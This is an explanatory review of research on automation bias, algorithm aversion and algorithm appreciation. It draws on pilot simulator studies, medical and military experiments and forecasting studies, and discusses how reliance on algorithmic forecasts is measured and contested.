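# Automation bias and how people accept or contest algorithmic forecasts

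## What automation bias is and how reliance on a forecast is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants, and so to repeat its errors. Suppose a doctor in an emergency department examines a woman with a fever. A program has calculated from her blood pressure and laboratory values that her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is 4 per cent, and the screen shows "low". The woman is also confused and breathing fast, but the program did not use either fact. The doctor shows automation bias if he has good reason to think that these signs outweigh the score but sends her home because the screen shows "low".

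The doctor here is the decision-maker, who sees the forecast and decides. The patient is the scored person, the one the forecast is about, and she may never learn that a score exists. A risk score is a number or category that gives the likelihood of an outcome for one person or case. It often comes with a recommendation, which is an instruction for acting on the score, such as "discharge". An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

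Automation bias has led to errors in real medical decisions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10 per cent. Clinicians can read electrocardiograms themselves, so they could have checked the computer's diagnosis against the tracing.

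### Errors of commission and omission

People make a commission error when they act on wrong automated advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in flight simulators, traced both errors in 1998 to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (cited in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

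Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 final-year medical students prescribe in a simulated system, with and without software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Compared with prescribing without the software, students made 58.8 per cent fewer errors when it was correct and 86.6 per cent more when it was incorrect. They missed errors when no alert came and acted on false alerts. The same tool can therefore be worth having and still lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone.

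Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It occurs when people who monitor a system detect its failures less well than people who do the task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending.

People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an algorithm's forecast although it is more accurate than the alternative. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person. Aversion is a mistake by definition, but appreciation is sensible if algorithms are better at the task, so the two are not exact opposites.

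In single cases, researchers define overreliance as following wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A person can do either without reasoning badly. For example, a doctor who follows a wrong score when she has no evidence against it has overrelied, but she may have made the best decision possible with the information she had.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Contrary evidence is therefore part of the concept of automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms by how the decision-maker treats that evidence. In weak automation bias, she follows the aid without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, like the doctor who never looks up from the screen. In strong automation bias, she follows the aid even though she is aware of that evidence, like the doctor who notices the confusion and discharges the patient anyway.

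Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible, or within reach, if someone with the expertise of the role could recognise the contradiction by making their best effort. A laboratory result six screens deep in the record would not qualify on a night with forty patients waiting, and a doctor who missed it would have done so because of workload rather than automation bias.

The division follows two rival explanations of the bias. One is that people save mental effort by relying on the output instead of searching for themselves. The other is that they trust the machine more than its abilities justify. Only the second readily explains why somebody would look at the contrary evidence and still go with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, which they think compromises the operator's autonomy and the duty to exercise human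 judgement. They are therefore interested in "reflection machines" and "defeaters", design tools that add friction before a person accepts advice.

It is unclear whether the strong form of automation bias exists. One piece of medical evidence is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own figure for the AI's. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times, about 7 per cent of all assisted estimates. The experiment did not control for confidence, so it cannot exclude the possibility that the experts were unsure of themselves and rationally deferred to a system that had served them well.

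Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data includes few people with such incomes, but he defers to it anyway, citing his good general experience with it. His low confidence does not excuse his deference, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

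The example works because of what the officer knew beforehand. Jovchevski and colleagues also rely on how decisions turn out, which seems less safe because a pathologist can have good reasons for switching and still be unlucky. Their better evidence is a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants judged whether another player would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated in the control group, compared with 44 per cent of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These people had formed their own view and dropped it to follow the AI's advice, although results from a laboratory game may not carry over to a hospital.

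### Weight of advice

For estimates on a scale, researchers can ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate and then compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates the risk of sepsis at 20 per cent, sees the program's forecast of 60 per cent and settles on 50 per cent, the weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75, meaning that she moved three quarters of the way to the forecast. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it in full, and a negative value that she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also does not show whether the change made the estimate more accurate, so a weight of 0.75 may be wise or foolish depending on whose estimate was better.

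In a yes/no decision, a person who receives advice can only keep her first judgement or switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes when the advice differs from that judgement: she can switch to right advice, switch to wrong advice, keep a right judgement or keep a wrong one. If the advice matches her first judgement, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only when the two initially disagree, and does so separately for right and wrong advice.

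Some experiments don't record people's judgements before showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* estimates acceptance in these experiments by comparing the advised group with a control group that had no AI. If 40 per cent of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10 per cent of the advised group do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate is 75 per cent. If the advised group disagrees with the AI more often than the control group does, the method records zero acceptance, so it cannot distinguish people who ignored the advice from people who reacted against it.

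Most experiments use a two-step design, in which participants decide before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this design. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that many real decisions have no independent first step, and that people may cling to their first answer. Switching rates from such experiments may well understate how much a doctor relies on a score she sees as soon as she opens the file.

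### Why a high rate of agreement does not prove bias

It is tempting to look at a judge or doctor who goes along with the machine nine times in ten and conclude that she has stopped thinking. The arithmetic does not support this. Take an aid that is right in 85 of 100 yes/no cases. Always following it costs 15 errors. Each right override removes one of those errors and each wrong override adds a new one:

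final errors = aid's errors − right overrides + wrong overrides

Rearranging the accuracy equations of Schoeffer and colleagues shows that a person is more accurate than the aid only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones.

| Decision-maker | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Agreement with the aid | Errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 0 | 100% | 15 |
| A | 9 | 11 | 80% | 17 |
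| B | 9 | 5 | 86% | 11 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 86% | 19 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 92% | 17 |

A overrides the aid 20 times and looks the most independent, but she does worse than someone who follows it blindly. B overrides it 14 times and does better than both. C also overrides it 14 times but makes eight more errors than B. With 14 overrides, a person could make anywhere from 71 to 99 right decisions, depending on which cases they override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that this range is widest when the rate of following equals the aid's accuracy, which is the rate one might expect from a well-calibrated person.

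Counting errors by type does not fix the problem. Of D's 17 errors, 12 come from following wrong advice and 5 from rejecting right advice, so by the usual count she relies on the aid too much. But she would make only 15 errors if she always followed it, which suggests that she relies on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find this contradiction in published research. They attribute it to defining appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which no one can do without already knowing the answer.

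Their alternative starts from the cases in which the person's own judgement y<sup>H</sup> and the AI's recommendation y<sup>AI</sup> differ. The reliance level is the probability that her final decision a matches the AI's in those cases:

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

Guo and colleagues compare a person who uses an AI's advice with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. The ideal's expected score is R, and the person's actual score is B. A third score, R<sup>m</sup>, falls between them and is the best the ideal could reach if it had to side with the AI exactly as often as the person does. The gap from R to R<sup>m</sup> is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap from R<sup>m</sup> to B, which they call discrimination loss, is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses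 by the most that a combination of person and AI could gain over the better of the two alone, which puts different experiments on one scale.

If B and C in the table faced the same cases and began with the same judgements, their reliance levels are equal and the eight-error difference between them is entirely discrimination loss. C needs help seeing when the aid is wrong, and telling her to trust it more or less would not give her that. Someone who misjudges how often the aid is right has a different problem, and showing them its accuracy on past cases might be enough to correct it.

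The ideal score depends on what information the person had and how useful it was, which an experimenter can control but a hospital or court usually cannot. So an agreement rate alone from a real workplace is weak evidence for or against automation bias.

### The evidence for AI systems, and the gap between trust and reliance

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and reports that more has accumulated for generative AI since January 2025. The size of the effect is uncertain and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Long-term studies are scarce, and researchers have little access to records of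 how people use these systems in practice.

In one experiment, 2,784 participants checked suggestions with an AI label in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. These results fit the explanations of automation bias as saved effort and as excess trust, so both may be right.

Attitudes matter, but they are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is how a person behaves in each case. Raees and Papangelis note that one person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever checking it, and another may distrust a system but have to use it. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust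 as neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many respondents did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable for predicting a person's behavior. They still preferred to use them, because a decision backed by a score carried less personal and professional risk. The result for the defendant may be the same as under automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues do not class it as such, because the judges are responding to institutional incentives and do not overestimate the tool.

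## Pilots, students and cadets who follow a machine's alert

In a flight simulator, researchers can decide in advance when an automated aid will be wrong and place accurate instruments next to it that show the error. Anyone who then follows the aid does so despite having better evidence available. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used this method in a research programme with NASA's Ames Research Center to measure how often automation bias leads to errors.

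### The flight task

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a moving target centred on their aircraft's symbol. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

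Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The other half had only the instruments. The aid was correct for 88 of the 100 events. It displayed nothing for six events that required a response, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

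Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent. Students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

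In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with an automated aid averaged 88.67 correct responses over 100 events, and students without it averaged 83.68. The paper reports that the students without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the events the aid missed but not for all 100. A student who always did what the aid displayed would have scored 88, so the students with the aid did hardly better than that, even though they also had a set of perfect instruments.

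On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of omission (r = 0.44) and commission (r = 0.66). Students who thought the aid had given many wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this is hard to interpret, since anyone who notices a wrong instruction will both count it and refuse to follow it.

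### Professional pilots, crews and accountability

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which professional pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five indicators of an engine fire besides the warning message. During the flight, the warning system reported an engine fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

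In a separate study that Aviation Today cites, 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment.

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka's group had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons, while the other monitored the same displays and did multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors, and the second person made no significant difference to either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusion in 2000. Professional two-person crews also made these errors in a parallel NASA study, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

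The students also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and they made 3.84 commission errors on average. Others learned that they must check, and made 3.31. The third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and made 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect. Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have no reminder to check when there is no alert.

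Accountability had a less clear effect. *Automation Bias*, the 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had reported the same association in studies of students and commercial pilots. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the association does not show that holding people accountable would make them check.

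### Failing to look, failing to see and disregarding what was seen

A person who follows a false fire warning may never have looked at the other instruments, or may have looked and given them too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that gave people both sources of information. In one, 70 students imagined that a cockpit computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to an airport.

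Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. The average was −0.01 for 69 other students given a scenario about a car, and 0.04 for 61 given one about a nuclear power plant. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to check the instruments, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

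The scenarios are weaker evidence for this than they may appear. Students read that the computer was right 50 per cent of the time and the gauges 80 per cent, so they didn't have to work out which was more reliable, and they had no aircraft to steer while they decided. They also preferred action in the car and nuclear scenarios. When one source recommended shutting down the reactor and the other recommended leaving it alone, students tended to choose the shutdown whichever source recommended it. In the flight task, following the aid's wrong instructions usually meant acting, while following the gauges usually meant doing nothing, so a preference for action may explain some of the commission errors.

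Recording what people look at provides better evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Most had an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and the clicks were recorded. When the aid made its first wrong diagnosis, 18 people followed it. Seven had not opened all the necessary readings, as Skitka's explanation predicts, but the other 11 had.

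Participants who caught the error had slowed down at readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on these readings than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who missed it had checked the readings out of routine without taking them in, and called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. They concluded that a commission error can arise in three ways: people don't open the readings, open them without taking them in, or take them in and follow the aid anyway.

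The second of these fits neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, because the person has looked at the evidence but not noticed that it contradicts the aid.

Pilots' memories are unreliable evidence of which of the three occurred. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A false memory formed afterwards can keep a pilot from learning that he made an error, though it cannot explain the error itself. Investigators should therefore prefer a log of what he looked at to his own account.

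Seeing the aid fail made people more careful. In the second experiment, participants who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of a session of four half-hour blocks went on to check 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent among those who had not. Skitka's students saw their aid fail 12 times in just over an hour. Aids in real cockpits fail much less often, so pilots may check less than these experiments suggest.

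### Cadets and the general public

The students and pilots studied in the 1990s mostly did different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether professional training protects people from automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares trained and untrained people on the same task. The trained group was 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers and did the task in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who did it in 2022.

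Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten scenarios in which they had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft they could not fully see. They gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice was labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source was either extensively tested and trained for the task (high confidence) or still in testing and training (low confidence). The advice was randomly right or wrong. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

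Cadets switched their answer in 6.5 per cent of cases and the public in 11.6 per cent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often on high-confidence advice (8.5 per cent) as on low-confidence advice (4.6 per cent), but whether the advice was labelled "AI" or "human" made no significant difference to them. Neither the confidence label nor the source label made a significant difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to confidence as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This response would be sensible in the field, where testing tends to improve systems, but in the experiment the confidence label was uninformative because the advice was correct at random.

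The researchers measured automation bias using the trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they also count trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

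Rejecting a correct output can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. They report that cadets in the experiment rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias.

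The number of trials casts doubt on that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets in five easier rounds make 1,180 trials, of which about 44 per cent, or 519, would have had AI advice. The analysis contains 516 trials. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have matched the first answer in about half of the trials with advice. The analysis therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI, and to count those who kept a right answer as having rejected right advice. If so, the 44 per cent is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

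It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). But in the statistical model, which also included membership of the West Point group, neither a person's score on this index nor their attitude to AI or practice score significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice.

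West Point also selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart. The difference in practice scores complicates the comparison most. The public classified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while cadets classified 77 per cent correctly. A person who is guessing has little reason to stand by her first answer. The gap between the groups remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Training may well help, as the training about errors in Skitka's crew experiment also suggests, but the comparison with the public cannot show how much. It also covers only commission errors, because participants could never revise an answer without first receiving advice.

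### From an alert to a forecast about a person

Omission errors probably occur with forecasts about people as well as in the cockpit. A doctor whose screen shows no sepsis warning is much like a student whose aid failed to announce a gauge in the red zone. Incomplete checking may be worse outside the simulator, because reading a case file takes longer than glancing at a gauge. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants with the most automated aid skipped part of the checking when a fault was complicated to verify.

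The error rates do not carry over to risk scores, because they depend on instruments that are always right. No instrument shows whether a defendant will miss his court date. The evidence against a risk score may be an interview or a letter from an employer, and either may be a worse guide than the score. A judge who sets the letter aside may be making the best decision available, whereas a student who ignored a perfect gauge was not. A single outcome also cannot show whether a score was accurate. If a score puts a man's risk of reoffending at 30 per cent and he reoffends, it may still have been accurate, since three in ten people with that score would be expected to reoffend.

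Decision-makers also have fewer chances to see a forecast fail. Manzey and colleagues' participants became more careful after one wrong diagnosis, which they could recognise within minutes. A bank that refuses a loan because of a low score never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The applicant can, however, object and supply evidence the score left out, if she knows the score exists and can reach someone with the power to change the decision.

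## Forecasters who reject or prefer an algorithm

The engineering students who saw a diagnostic aid fail then checked it more carefully. People who watch a forecasting model fail may go further and stop using it, even if their own forecasts are worse. Experiments published in 2015 found this effect and named it algorithm aversion. Yet people who have not seen a model fail often give its advice more weight than the same advice from other people. A second set of experiments, published in 2019, found this preference and named it algorithm appreciation.

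### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each of a series of real applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. The model used the same facts.

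The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 90. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and the true results. A second made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. They had to use the same source for all ten.

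In the paid round, the model's forecasts missed by 22.1 percentiles on average, compared with 26.6 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it outperform them. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 in the group that had seen only the model's results. People who saw their own larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

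People who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it in two online studies, with 410 and then 1,036 participants. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers and could earn up to $1 for a single forecast. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the smaller study, though, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better than they did. In another laboratory study, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant. They too chose the model less often if they had seen its results, so attachment to one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation.

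Part of the explanation may be that people expected too much of the model. In the larger airline study, the control group thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. People who had seen its forecasts estimated about 15. It was reasonable to think less of the model after seeing its errors, but a mistake to choose a forecaster who did worse. People who saw only the model's errors had no human record to compare them with, so the best evidence comes from the 741 people across the five studies who saw both. Of these, 610 had seen the model do better than the human.

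The model in the admissions task was also not very good. If the applicants' percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answered 50 every time would have missed by 25 on average, hardly worse than the model. The airline task is more convincing because its model missed by about four places on average, while someone who ranked every state 25th would have missed by 12.5.

### The same advice under two labels

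Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people rely more on the same advice when they think an algorithm produced it. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph. Some then read that earlier participants had guessed 163 pounds on average, and others read that an algorithm had calculated 163 pounds from earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took an average. Participants could then revise their guess, and an accurate final answer entered them in a draw for $10.

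The weight of advice was higher for the algorithm in this experiment and in four others:

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from an algorithm | Weight of advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' places in the pop chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether a stranger would like a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a man's weight, with advice from one person or an algorithm | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
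| Make a visual estimate, knowing how many people the advice drew on | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the last of these experiments, participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human advice came from one of those people. For the greatest accuracy, they should have moved all the way to the algorithm's figure and halfway to the single person's. They moved 66 percentage points less than they should have towards the algorithm's figure and 26 points less towards the person's. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it too little.

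Specialists did not expect these results. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, with a $100 prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give less weight to the algorithm than to people.

### How the same person can show both

The first difference between the two teams' experiments is that some of Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while none of Logg's had when they decided how far to follow it. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, which had not seen it fail either, preferred the model or were indifferent. The results conflict only if one reads Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, as many later authors did.

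People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on whose forecast is the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave the airline task from Dietvorst's control condition to 403 people, who could earn up to $1 for one forecast. The algorithm was the choice of 88 per cent of those who could otherwise use another participant's forecast, but only 66 per cent of those who could otherwise use their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted another participant.

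Whether people appear to reject an algorithm also depends on how they are allowed to answer. Dietvorst's participants had to take all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas most of Logg's could move part of the way toward the advice they were given. Suppose Maria thinks a student will score at the 40th percentile in a mathematics test, and a model forecasts the 70th. She has seen the model make some large errors, so if she could combine the two forecasts, she would give the model's 40 per cent of the weight and answer with the 52nd percentile. If she must bet on one forecast, she bets on her own, and a researcher records algorithm aversion because the model is more accurate on average.

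Now suppose that Maria can revise her estimate of 40 instead. The model forecasts 70, so she moves 40 per cent of the way to its forecast and answers 52. If the same forecast had come from another participant, she would have moved only 20 per cent of the way and answered 46. A researcher who compares these answers records algorithm appreciation, although Maria's opinion of the model has not changed.

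An all-or-nothing choice can also make a small loss of confidence look large. If Maria had given the model 55 per cent of the weight before she saw it fail, she would have bet on it then and against it afterwards, even though her revised estimate would have fallen only from 56.5 to 52. This does not account for Dietvorst's result, because everyone within each of his studies faced the same kind of choice and the groups differed only in what they had seen. Still, the share of people who abandon a model is a poor measure of how much confidence they have lost in it.

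Responses to algorithms also differ with expertise. Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals, mostly working in national security for the American government. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally start its exit from the European Union. The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they resisted advice in general rather than algorithms in particular.

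When advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals forecast the three events less accurately than the lay people did. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Three events are weak evidence for this, especially since the advice put the chance of sanctions at 12 per cent and sanctions were imposed. People who ignored the advice on that question may have made better forecasts.

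### Control over a forecast

People might be more willing to use a model if they can change its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people who forecast 20 school students' percentiles in a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. All learned that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

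Next, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment among 816 online participants. Only 47 per cent of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 71 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 5 or 10 percentiles and 68 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 2. Participants adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average.

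With a limit of 2 percentiles, people still have to choose between using the model's forecast almost unchanged and not using it at all. Maria could lower the model's forecast from 70 to 68, but she believes the right figure is 52. If people wanted to adjust the forecast in order to correct the model, a limit this tight should have put many of them off. It did not, which suggests that they valued having some say, whatever its effect on the forecast.

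This control over a detail falls well short of contestability, which requires a practical ability to challenge a forecast and have it changed. A teacher who knows that a student was ill during the exams behind the model's forecast may have grounds to move it by 30 percentiles. If she can move it by only 2, she cannot act on what she knows, and the student being scored has no say.

Still, there is a good argument for limiting adjustments. In a final study of 818 people, those who chose to adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely and 24.5 for those who chose to forecast alone. Because people picked their own method, differences in care or skill may explain part of the gap. But in the earlier studies, large adjustments also tended to make the forecasts worse.

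The participants had nothing to add, however, because the model used every fact they could see. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and others, which found that experts' large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts reduced error, while their small ones did not help. In such a company, a tight limit on adjustments would rule out the valuable large changes and permit only the small ones.

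A feeling of control may also weaken people's response to evidence of error. In the final study, participants made ten forecasts using a method the researchers had assigned, and then learned how well they had done. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied and less confident. Those who could adjust the forecasts did not become significantly less satisfied or confident, although they had done no better. This helps a company that wants its staff to use a good model, but it could also make the people best placed to complain about a bad model less inclined to do so.

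### What later research supports

Two meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that people do not consistently reject or prefer algorithms. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). Reactions depended on the domain and on what the experimenters called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that these reactions are changing quickly and are often an artefact of how researchers study them.

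*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes two conditions that determine which reaction occurs. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people prefer AI only when it seems capable and the decision doesn't call for personal treatment. They are averse to it when either condition is not met. This fits Logg's photograph task, in which nobody needed personal treatment. It also fits a 2006 experiment, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. The dating experiment fits less easily, although its participants were predicting a stranger's tastes and would not be going on a date themselves.

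These averages do not measure how often people follow a forecast, because *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* covers some experiments that measured attitudes and others that measured behaviour.

The results of the trust game described earlier fit Logg's result, but those of the aircraft task given to cadets and the public do not. It seems safest to say that lay people often prefer algorithmic advice on impersonal questions with a right answer, before they have seen the algorithm fail.

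Dietvorst found that people are less willing to use a model after seeing it err. This finding has better support than the general aversion to algorithms that others read into it. The effect appeared in all four of the 2015 studies that tested for it, and in the follow-up, people who could not adjust the model also lost confidence in it. Logg and colleagues cite an exception, a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

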